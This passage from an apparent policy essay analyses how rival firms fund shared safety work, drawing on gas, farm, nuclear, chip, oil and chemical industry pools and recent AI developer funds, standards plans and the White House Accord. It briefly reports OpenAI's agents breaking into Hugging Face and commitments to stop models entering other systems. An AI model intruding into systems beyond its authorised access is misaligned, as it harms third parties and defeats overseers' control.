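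Barrett makes a similar argument about climate change in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies and would lose enough by crossing it, each has a strong reason to do its part, so the threat of catastrophe itself enforces the agreement.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups of ten contributed poker chips to avert a shared loss. When players knew that 150 chips would be enough, most groups reached the target. When they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, contributions fell far short. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated the level of uncertainty about the threshold above which cooperation should collapse,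 and behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that level.

Nobody knows how much safety research would prevent an AI catastrophe, so a general research fund resembles the experiments with an uncertain threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a 2025 review of these experiments, notes that people contribute more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when there is none. Developers might find it easier to pay for specific projects with a known cost than for open-ended research.

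### Self-governed commons and clubs

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom was an influential critic of Olson's view. She studied communities that managed their own pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed farmers to send only as many cows to the shared alpine pasture as they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

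In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified conditions that long-lived arrangements tended to share:

- The resource and its users had clear boundaries.
- The rules suited local conditions and divided costs in proportion to benefits.
- Most users could take part in changing the rules.
- Monitors were users themselves or answered to them.
- Penalties began small and grew with repeated offences.
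- Users had cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Governments let them make their own rules.
- Larger systems consisted of smaller ones within them.

Frontier developers could meet several of these conditions, since they are few, know one another and could write their own rules on shares and penalties. Graduated penalties would suit them better than an all-or-nothing threat to close the pool, because the other developers might not carry out that threat. Monitoring is harder, since a developer's spending is less visible than the cows a neighbour grazes on shared pasture.

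The larger difficulty is that a safety pool has weaker boundaries. Törbel could keep outsiders' cows off the pasture, so a farmer who rejected the rules lost access to it, but a developer that rejects a safety pool can still benefit from whatever the pool publishes. New developers can also appear faster than new families in an Alpine village.

A club offers the same kind of protection by withholding part of the benefit from outsiders. In the five-firm model, a firm that leaves the full pool nets 800 because it gets everything the other four pay for. If they could withhold more than three-eighths of that benefit, the firm would net less than the 500 it gets by staying, so it would stay. The two-firm coalition would then grow until all five had joined. When the model includes rivalry, the members would have to withhold about 62 per cent, because an outsider also gains a competitive advantage.

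The members might share test results, incident reports or computing power only with one another, but withholding works poorly for the most important safety work. If a method prevents a rival's model from helping someone make a biological weapon, the members are safer when the rival has it. They would therefore have good reason to share the method eventually, and the rival might count on that.

Investors, insurers and large customers could supply the missing penalty for staying out of the full pool. A firm gains $300 million a year by staying out, or about $396 million with rivalry, so a penalty that reliably exceeded this gain would keep it in. Without rivalry, losing $1 billion of sales a year would be enough for a developer that earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales. A government department or a group of banks might impose that loss by buying only from members.

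An investor that owned shares in several developers would count the benefits to all of them, much as an authority does. An insurer that covered several developers would gain whenever shared research reduced their accidents, and it could charge non-members more, although developers that aren't required to have insurance could go without it. Each of these parties is also tempted to let others put pressure on developers, which economists call second-order free riding. For example, if one bank refuses to buy from a cheaper supplier outside the pool, every other bank shares the safety benefit without paying the higher price. This is less of a problem for a single large buyer than for many small ones.

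### Where a national authority stops

A government can end free riding among the firms under its law, but it cannot compel firms outside its jurisdiction. Suppose three of the five firms operate in one country and two in another. The first government can make its three firms pay 300 each, for a pool of 900, which is more than twice what the voluntary coalition raises. The two foreign firms pay nothing and net 600 each. Their government has no reason to add to the pool, because 900 already exceeds the 400 it would want for its own two firms.

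The two governments could still agree on a pool of 2,500. An equal charge of 500 per firm would fail, because the two firms would each net less than the 600 they already get without paying. But if the three firms paid 600 each and the two paid 350 each, the three would net 400 each and the two 650 each, and both countries would gain. If either government refused, the agreement would end, because the other could not continue it alone. Compulsion at home can therefore make an international agreement easier to reach, because two governments negotiate instead of five firms.

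Each government would still have to trust the other to keep collecting. If the second government let its firms skip their payments for a year, each firm would net about 848. The threat of returning to a pool of 900 would deter that government only if its δ were about 0.80 or higher. Governments have been reluctant to punish one another under the EU's budget pact.

With more countries, the membership problem returns in full, even if they form separate regional pools. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's result still holds with two agreements when there are many participants. Having two agreements also adds the risk that members will want to switch from one to the other.

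Dasdan thinks it is harder to reach agreement on AI than it was on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, because civilian and military uses of AI are difficult to separate, outsiders cannot verify what a country is doing, and entry is cheap. Entry to the frontier is more expensive than he suggests, since the largest models need a great deal of computing power, and few countries have developers that can afford it.

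This allows an agreement to begin with a small group of countries. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) describes growing interest in climate deals that a few countries make before the full United Nations talks. Many observers read the 2014 joint announcement by the United States and China as an attempt to encourage less willing countries to act. For AI safety, an agreement between the few governments that have frontier developers would cover most of the firms that matter, even if no other country joined.

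## What rivals in other industries have paid for together

Gas pipeline companies, chip makers, oil companies and nuclear plant operators have paid into shared funds or opened their sites to shared inspectors. How similar their situation was to that of AI developers depends mainly on whether firms could refuse to pay and whether the paying firms were competitors. It is usually easy to find out how much money they raised, but much harder to find out what it achieved.

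### A charge on natural gas

From 1978, customers of most large US gas pipelines paid a small charge on every unit of gas to fund shared research. The money went to the Gas Research Institute (GRI), a non-profit that hired laboratories and universities to do the work. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines, approved the institute's programme and the charge. By the early 1990s the charge supported a budget of about $200 million a year (Crow, 1992, *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research*).

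At first the pipelines had little reason to object. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) explains that they added the charge to a regulated price and passed the money on, so it cost them nothing. Customers had to pay the charge, but a pipeline could resign from GRI.

Competition gave the pipelines a reason to leave GRI. FERC orders in 1985 and 1992 opened the gas market, and customers began to demand discounts, but each pipeline still owed GRI a fixed sum. Suppose a pipeline owed $10 million but had to waive the charge on 40 per cent of its gas to keep its customers. Its shareholders would have to cover the missing $4 million. Two pipelines resigned over losses of this kind, and others threatened to follow.

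To keep the rest, FERC let pipelines waive the charge and hand over only what they collected. By 1997 it had concluded that this voluntary system was failing. William Hogan, an economist on GRI's board, told FERC that free riding would eliminate the funding. FERC proposed a charge that no interstate pipeline could waive or escape by leaving GRI. The charge would pay only for research with widely spread benefits, such as work on safety and the environment. GRI had about $90 million of such projects that year. Companies could fund its other research voluntarily.

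The industry opposed the plan and negotiated an end to the charge. Under the 1998 settlement, funding fell from $164 million that year to $60 million a year from 2002 to 2004 and then stopped, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998). In 2004 GRI's successor, the Gas Technology Institute, asked for a new charge worth $48 million a year. Objectors included fertiliser makers, gas producers and state consumer advocates. FERC rejected the request in its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) because the institute was bound by GRI's promise to give up the charge.

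Voluntary payments replaced only a small part of the money. *History of U.S. Natural Gas R&D* (Edelstein, 2017) reports that 30 states had approved some research funding by their gas utilities by 2017, but that the institute received only about $15 million a year from it. Soon after the charge ended, Howard's *Research and Development in Natural Gas Transmission and Distribution* presented an industry study which found that long-term basic research had almost disappeared. Most of the remaining research dealt with near-term problems, such as monitoring pipes and preventing damage to them.

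The size of customers' loss is less certain. Edelstein, who worked for the successor institute, claims the research returned four to nine dollars to gas consumers for every dollar spent. He credits it with the first high-efficiency furnace and with early work on shale gas. But the federal government also paid for shale research and private drillers took most of the commercial risk, so GRI's share of the credit is hard to establish.

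Thomas proposes collecting an AI safety levy from suppliers of computing power, who would pass it on to developers. GRI's gas charge worked the same way until pipelines had to compete with other energy sources that did not carry it. A cloud provider would be in a similar position if it lost customers to untaxed data centres abroad.

The payers can also challenge how an authority spends the money. After large industrial users complained about GRI's work on new uses for gas, a federal appeals court told FERC in 1989 to weigh whether GRI's research would benefit the customers paying for it. A law creating an AI levy would need to settle whether the research must help the developers that pay or could serve the public more broadly.

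### Farm levies and the right to a refund

US farmers pay for shared research and advertising through levies on each bale, animal or bushel they sell. Cotton growers first tried a voluntary payment of a dollar a bale in the early 1960s, but it raised too little. In 1966 they approved a levy of the same size by referendum, with a refund for any grower who asked. By the time Congress abolished refunds in 1990, growers were reclaiming about a third of the money. Congress also extended the levy to imported cotton, so foreign growers no longer benefited without paying.

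About two-thirds of the money stayed in the fund even when cotton growers could claim refunds, which suggests that many firms will pay if payment is the default. But each farmer had only a small sum to reclaim, and the paperwork for a refund would not deter a developer that owed hundreds of millions of dollars.

Cattle producers voted down a national levy in 1977 and again in 1980. Congress created one of a dollar a head from 1986, and 79 per cent of those voting approved it in 1988. The economist Harry Kaiser estimated in 2014 that each dollar had returned $11.20 to producers over the previous eight years. The board that spends the levy commissioned his estimate and had an interest in a high figure.

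A levy can also outlast its members' support. In 2000, 53 per cent of the pork producers who voted wanted to end their levy, but the government reached a settlement with the main producers' association and kept it. Farmers are easier to bring into a pool than AI developers because they sell nearly identical goods at a market price. A levy on every animal puts no farmer at a disadvantage to another, and one farmer's success does little harm to the others.

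### Nuclear operators and the bill after an accident

Nuclear operators in the United States must help pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site carries private liability insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator owes a retrospective premium, a contribution due only after the event. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the maximum premium at about $158 million per reactor in a 2023 rule, with no more than about $24.7 million due in any one year, so paying it in full would take more than six years. The premiums for 95 reactors, a possible 5 per cent surcharge and the site's own insurance add up to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

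Operators must take part, but in return the Act caps the industry's liability at that total. No accident has yet triggered the retrospective premiums, and the site's own insurance covered the claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. So it is uncertain how easily the government could collect billions of dollars from companies that had done nothing wrong.

The retrospective premiums give an operator little extra reason to be careful. An operator that causes an accident owes the same amount per reactor as every other operator. With 95 reactors sharing the cost, it pays only about 1 per cent for each one it owns. In theory, the other operators should therefore police it, but Congress added the shared premiums in 1975 and operators set up no common inspectorate until after Three Mile Island. Trout uses this history to argue that making AI developers collectively liable might not be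 enough to make them cooperate.

The insurance on each site does more to reward care, because American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that provides all of it, charges more where its inspectors find problems. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*.

Trout also describes a 1981 study that used premiums to work out how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core. The study's estimate was about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, compared with once in 20,000 years in a leading government estimate. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers charge extra for uncertainty, which would raise the risk implied by their premiums, but they also lose money if they underestimate a danger. A developer that reports on its own safety has less reason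 to be cautious.

### Electricity research before and after competition

Electric utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972, after senators had proposed a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity. Membership was voluntary, but most large utilities joined. They had regional monopolies, so contributing did not help competitors take their customers, and state regulators usually let them recover their dues through electricity prices.

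The institute came under pressure in the 1990s as governments opened electricity markets to competition. Congress's auditors reported in 1996 that large utilities had cut their research spending by about a third in three years. EPRI, which had sold its research as a single package, began to let members choose and pay for individual programmes. This made it easier to stay a member but favoured research a utility could use itself over work that mainly benefited others.

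EPRI survived on voluntary dues, while GRI lost a charge that the federal government had approved, so compulsion alone cannot explain which of the two energy institutes lasted longer. Howard notes that the electricity industry kept a long-term basic research programme after the gas industry had nearly lost its own. Public money may explain part of the difference, since in 2006 the federal government spent $89 million on research for electricity networks and $12 million for gas networks. Research spending also fell sharply in Britain's privatised energy industries, according to PSIRU's *The Future of Research and Development in the UK Gas Industry*, so the pressure on research budgets was not unique to American institutions.

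### Chip makers that shared research

Unlike the utilities of the 1970s, the 14 US chip makers that founded SEMATECH in 1987 were direct competitors. Alarmed by the success of Japanese firms, they set up the consortium to improve their manufacturing. They accounted for 80 per cent of US semiconductor sales and paid half of its annual budget of about $240 million, according to Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992). The Defense Department paid $100 million, and state and local governments provided the rest. Each member owed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

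According to a 1994 history by Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman, SEMATECH's members were reluctant to reveal their own production methods, so the consortium turned to improving the equipment they all bought from outside suppliers. This helped every member without exposing what set it apart. AI developers might similarly find it easier to pool money for testing tools than for research that reveals how they train their models.

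Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated how joining the consortium affected companies' own research spending. They compared members with other US chip makers, controlling for lasting differences between firms, firm age and industry-wide changes in each year. Members cut their research spending relative to the others by an estimated $300 million a year in total, more than the consortium's entire budget.

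*High Tech R&D Subsidies*, the working paper behind the study, describes two possible effects of SEMATECH. The consortium might have committed its members to spend more on research that also benefited others, or it might have let them share results and stop duplicating one another's work. The cut in spending fits the second explanation better. It also weakens the case for the subsidy, because firms that save money by sharing research have reason to pay for that research themselves.

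The estimate is too weak to settle the matter, since the National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally statistically significant. Spending figures also cannot show whether a firm has stopped duplicating its rivals' research or stopped doing useful research of its own. In a safety pool, the latter would be displacement, and an AI safety pool would need to measure the work itself to tell the two apart.

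SEMATECH's members kept funding it after federal support ended in 1996, which suggests that they valued it, but three of the original 14 had left by then. US chip makers also regained some of their market share. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, however, Irwin and Klenow thought a weaker dollar, trade agreements with Japan and the declining importance of memory chips explained more of the recovery than SEMATECH did.

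### Oil companies after the Gulf spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and left a BP well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. In July, during a government suspension of deepwater drilling, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell pledged $1 billion to build equipment that could contain a future leak. They formed the Marine Well Containment Company to own the equipment, and BP and five others later joined.

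The founders had seen a competitor's accident shut down their own operations. But the government also gave companies a strong private reason to pay. From November 2010, an operator that wanted to drill in deep water had to show that it could obtain suitable containment equipment. Companies could join the new body, pay it for access or use another provider. The first company to receive a deepwater permit under the new rules relied on a rival system run by Helix, a contractor that served many smaller producers.

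The pool delivered the equipment it promised. An initial system was ready in early 2011, and the following year regulators had the company test its main device by lowering it to the seabed in nearly 7,000 feet of water. It would be harder to show that the pool made spills less likely, because it paid for equipment to stop leaks, not for safer drilling.

The permit rule also limited free riding. Any company can benefit from a cleaner sea without paying, but it cannot drill without access to containment equipment. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to have access to a shared incident-response team before releasing a dangerous model. Such a condition would be harder to attach to published safety research.

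### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The accident at Three Mile Island led to a more ambitious form of cooperation. Within months, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO inspects each plant, rates it and recommends improvements. At first it relied mostly on peer pressure, since executives did not want their counterparts at other companies to see them fall behind.

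Membership later became much harder to give up. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an operator-owned mutual insurer, sells policies only to INPO members, so an operator that left would lose its policy as well as the industry's goodwill. Trout reports that the insurer also uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to cover and what to charge.

INPO can also turn to a public regulator, the NRC, which has the power to close plants, much as FINRA works under the SEC. According to Trout, INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. Without the threat of NRC action, the company's board could have ignored INPO's criticism.

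Trout considers INPO an unusually effective example of self-regulation, and safety in the US nuclear industry improved markedly after 1979. INPO's share of the improvement is uncertain, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same period and operators gained experience. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

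Companies that share a reputation can also have reason to hide bad news. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging details about both companies began to emerge. Trout says they settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear operators, who feared more bad publicity. AI developers that policed one another might also be tempted to hide bad news, which is a reason to give an outside regulator direct access to their findings.

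When INPO began, its members mostly held regional monopolies, as EPRI's did. Many of them later faced competition, and utilities cut their research budgets to save money, but every nuclear operator stayed in INPO. Leaving would have put an operator's insurance and its standing with the regulator at risk.

### Chemical companies without outside checks

The US chemical industry faced a similar loss of trust after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Four years later its main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that members had to follow. In its early years, members reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

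Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known early test of the programme in 2000, using plants' toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that it had helped members improve faster, and members appeared to be improving more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want its reputation without changing their behaviour.

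Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found more mixed results in two studies from 2013. In one, they compared plants in the programme with similar plants outside it, using data from 1988 to 2001, and found that taking part raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent. In the other, they found that taking part reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69 per cent.

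The same programme may therefore have worked against accidents but failed against routine pollution. This is probably because an accident can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary AI safety code could produce a similar pattern.

The association began to require certification by outside auditors in 2005. The data in both 2013 studies end before then, so their findings describe the programme when it depended on members to report honestly. The auditors certify a company's management system, which is easier to inspect than its results, but certification does not guarantee that pollution or accidents will fall.

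### Where payment held up

| | Could a firm refuse? | Did the payers compete? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Research Institute | Customers could not; pipelines could resign | Increasingly, from the mid-1980s | Pipelines resigned; the charge ended in 2004 |
| Cotton levy | Yes, by claiming a refund, until Congress ended refunds | Little, since they sold at a market price | Growers reclaimed about a third while they could |
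| Price-Anderson premiums | No | Little at first | No accident has triggered payment |
| EPRI | Yes | Little until the 1990s | It survived, but utilities cut research |
| SEMATECH | Yes | Yes | It outlived its federal subsidy; members appear to have cut their own research |
| Marine Well Containment Company | Yes, but drilling required access to some such system | Yes | It built and tested the equipment |
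| INPO | Yes, at the risk of losing insurance | Little at first | All operators joined; safety improved, for several possible reasons |
| Responsible Care | Yes, by leaving the trade association | Yes | Members had more pollution but fewer accidents than similar non-members |

Firms paid most reliably when refusing would have lost them something else, such as insurance or a drilling permit. These penalties can support a larger pool than the stable coalition firms would form on their own. They depended on an insurer or regulator that could turn a firm away, but AI developers can currently train and release most models without approval from either.

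The chip makers and oil companies cooperated even though they were rivals from the start. But competition did put pressure on funds that had developed among monopolies, including one with a compulsory charge. The industries that cooperated while competing also chose projects that gave no member much advantage over another, such as improving the equipment they bought from common suppliers.

Each of the voluntary arrangements arose from something more than the firms' shared interest. EPRI's founders faced the threat of a federal tax, SEMATECH had a large subsidy, and the oil companies and nuclear operators each acted soon after a disaster. Responsible Care also followed a disaster, but its members polluted more than similar companies outside it, so a disaster can bring firms together without making the arrangement work.

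Eight well-known cases cannot show how often such arrangements succeed, because pools that collapsed early, or that rivals discussed but never formed, leave fewer records and attract fewer studies. AI developers may also be in a race that one firm could win outright, which was not true of any of these industries.

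## What AI developers have pooled and promised so far

AI developers already share some safety spending, though much less than the gas or chip industries did. By early 2026 their two main research funds had announced a combined total of about $50 million, part of it from governments and philanthropists. Companies give to both funds voluntarily and can stop at any time. In the autumn of 2026 many more developers made safety promises, but these mostly concern how each company manages its own models.

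### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for the safe development of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Membership fees pay for the Forum's staff and working groups, which compare methods such as red teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

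The four founders launched a separate AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for research by independent scientists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put its size at more than $10 million. Philanthropists supplied some of that money, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*, so the companies gave less than the full amount. Even if they had paid $10 million in equal shares, each would have given $2.5 million in a single payment. By comparison, SEMATECH, the chip makers' consortium, charged its largest members up to $15 million a year.

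The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first, with advice from outside experts and company staff. The Forum took over in 2025, which moved decisions about the fund closer to the companies that pay for it. Late that year, the Forum announced about $5 million in grants for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents.

These sums are tiny compared with the developers' income. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, or roughly $10 million every 13 minutes. In 2026, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic impact, about 20 times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Lack of money therefore doesn't explain why the fund is so small.

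Free riding could explain the fund's small size, since in the five-firm model the pool is small when each firm chooses its own contribution. But the fund would also be small if the developers thought they could do the research better themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety research that their rivals can use for free, so they spend more on shared safety than they put into the fund. The cost of that published work is harder to estimate.

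In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. Members can keep these warnings from outsiders, at least for a while, so a company that left would lose access to them. The research funded by the grants gives companies no such reason to stay, because anyone can read it.

A member can still free ride by listening to the others' warnings and keeping quiet about its own failures. Reporting a serious flaw mostly benefits the other members, and it may embarrass the company or help a competitor. The Forum has not published the full agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member that hides a flaw would face any consequence.

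### A public body that spends private money

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The money came from the British government and partners that included a Canadian government institute, research foundations, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Amazon also offered computing power. The project gives researchers grants of up to £1 million to study how to keep AI systems under control and acting as people intend.

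In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and that the total had reached £27 million, or about $36 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, a little over a fifth. The first round of grants went to about 60 projects in eight countries.

The institute chooses the projects with help from outside experts. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection and would let the institute fund more of the proposals it had already vetted. A developer that worried about a rival steering the research would find this easier to accept than a fund run by that rival. Both the companies and ministers, who answer to Parliament, check how the institute spends the money.

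The institute also tests the models of companies that give to the project. A company might hope that its gift would earn it a gentler examination, or at least a friendlier relationship. The money goes to outside researchers as grants and does not pay the institute's testers, which reduces this risk somewhat. The risk would grow if company gifts became a large part of the institute's budget.

Public money can displace private money. Without an agreement, the five firms in the model stop contributing when the pool reaches $100 million. If a government added $60 million with no conditions, the firms would cut their own total from $100 million to $40 million, and the pool would be no larger. With rivalry, they would stop at $25 million, so they would contribute nothing once the government had put in $60 million.

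OpenAI gave its money after the government had already paid. The gift was small enough that goodwill or an interest in particular research could have justified it, but those motives may not justify a much larger one. A government that wanted a larger gift could promise to add money only when companies did.

The institute has some of the powers of a central authority, since it decides how to spend other people's contributions, but it cannot set how much anyone contributes. OpenAI could decline to give to the next round without losing access to the research, and developers that have never contributed are not required to start.

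### An authority planned by three developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to go further and create a body that would set safety standards for the most capable models. Hassabis publicly proposed something similar in July 2026. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already in talks before 12 September, when Amodei called on developers to coordinate testing and audits. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

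The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a partnership with industry and drafted an executive order, but Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's fuller account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

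On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

According to 李, the authority would support independent testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards and decide who was qualified to audit them. The working group had not agreed whether the authority should also test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

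Membership was also unsettled. The planners did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models, though the authority's standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. Without a law behind it, the authority could not make Meta submit to an evaluation. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would shut out open-source developers who had little part in writing them. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is similarly wary of antitrust exemptions for AI companies.

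The three companies have not said publicly how they would divide the cost. If the authority spent the $200 million a year that Thomas estimates for a staff of 200, an equal split would be about $67 million each. As with the jointly funded testing centre, a company would be tempted to leave if it expected the other two to carry on and pay $100 million each, because it could still use the published standards.

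Influence over the standards gives each company a private reason to stay, much like the private rewards Olson thought large groups needed. It also gives each company a reason to prefer standards its own models already meet. Companies would have more to lose by leaving if insurers or large customers accepted only audits by people the authority had certified, but the authority's enforcement powers are still undecided.

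Accounts conflict on whether the authority has started work. In September, OpenAI confirmed only efforts to create a standards body, and The Information described a plan to launch it later. The working group was then still considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, and had not yet approached some of them. The evidence from the companies and The Information therefore supports describing the authority as planned rather than operating.

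### The White House Accord

The companies that objected to a new regulator were willing to sign a weaker agreement. On 29 September Meta and Nvidia joined Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems. Each also promised an outside assessment and an independent board committee to review its progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start".

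The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the presidential task force on AI. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, attended in its place. CNA reports the schedule that the White House published:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways.
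- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board is also to meet and review whether the company is keeping to the Accord.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the companies must deliver plans for managing cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of December. The article also notes that they must hire an auditor by then but have no deadline for finishing an audit or putting the full safeguards into practice. The parties have not defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover.

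The companies will also have to choose auditors before the industry has agreed on who is qualified. The planned standards authority would certify auditors, but its founders hoped to launch it only around the end of the year. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still meet the deadline.

Under the Accord, each company pays for its own staff, auditor and controls, and no developer receives money or research from another, so the Accord creates no pool. The controls could still protect outsiders such as the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

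A common timetable can still ease competitive pressure, because a developer that moves engineers from new products to safety loses less ground if its rivals do the same in the same month. Matched contributions to a pool work the same way. The Accord would have this effect only if the companies trusted one another to do the work as well as announce it.

Competitive pressure can weaken a company's controls from within. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives pushed for faster model testing months before the Hugging Face attack, and that staff concerns about security went unheeded. A safety team and a board committee might have given those employees someone else to turn to, but would have been less useful if the committee shared the executives' priorities.

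The Accord is more like the EU's Stability and Growth Pact than a safety fund, but it lacks the Pact's numerical limits and outside monitor. The companies write their own minimum standards and hire their own auditors.

Missing a deadline carries no stated penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the Accord as nonbinding, though Semafor thought the meeting gave it more weight. A company that ignores the dates may still face consequences. Ferguson heads the task force with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and the FTC can investigate companies and take them to court. The task force has also told developers to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work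 with a 120-day clock*).

### Who signs and who pays

| | Who pays | How much | Who decides | Who checks | What a defaulter loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Fees not announced | The members | The members | Probably access to shared warnings |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and philanthropists | More than $10 million in total | The Forum, which manages the grants | The Forum | Nothing stated |
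| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and foundations | £27 million by February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | The institute, which answers to ministers | Nothing stated |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not announced | Not announced | Leaders not yet announced | Auditors it would certify | Undecided |
| White House Accord | Each company, for its own controls | No common sum | Each company, within shared terms | Its own auditor and board committee; the task force follows progress | No stated penalty |

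The Alignment Project comes closest to delegation because a body that does not compete with the contributors decides how to spend their money. Full delegation would also include the power to set and collect what contributors owe, which the project lacks.

The AI Safety Fund is a small negotiated agreement. Its founders agreed on a purpose and a sum but announced no yearly target or formula for sharing later costs. The Forum's agreement on information was also negotiated, but its parties share warnings rather than money.

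The planned standards authority would combine the two designs, because its founders would negotiate its creation and then delegate the writing of standards to it. They could agree to obey those standards, but they could not give the authority power over Meta, because they have no such power themselves.

The White House Accord sets shared targets and deadlines for each company's own conduct, an idea borrowed from the contracts approach to public budgets. It is neither delegation nor a negotiated agreement on contributions.

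Two other sets of promises from late 2026 resemble the Accord. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that they agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. An early warning is useful to every other developer, so this promise comes closer to pooling than most of the Accord does. It is unclear how anyone will enforce it.

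The Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development, followed within weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the developers that accepted them, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. King Charles had invited developers to a meeting in Scotland, and the negotiations that followed took about two months.

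More companies have tended to join the agreements that require less of them. Four developers put money into the AI Safety Fund and three are planning the standards authority, while six signed the Accord and ten signed the Paris call. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a new regulator and then signed the Accord, which has no penalties. This pattern fits Barrett's finding that large treaties tend to be stable only where they add little to what the parties would do anyway.

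The pattern has exceptions. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, though its promises look no more expensive than the Accord's. The US government had not signed it either, and a company may care more about which government is asking than about what it has to promise. The companies also signed these agreements within a few months of one another and after widely reported accidents, so the number of signatures partly reflects public pressure.

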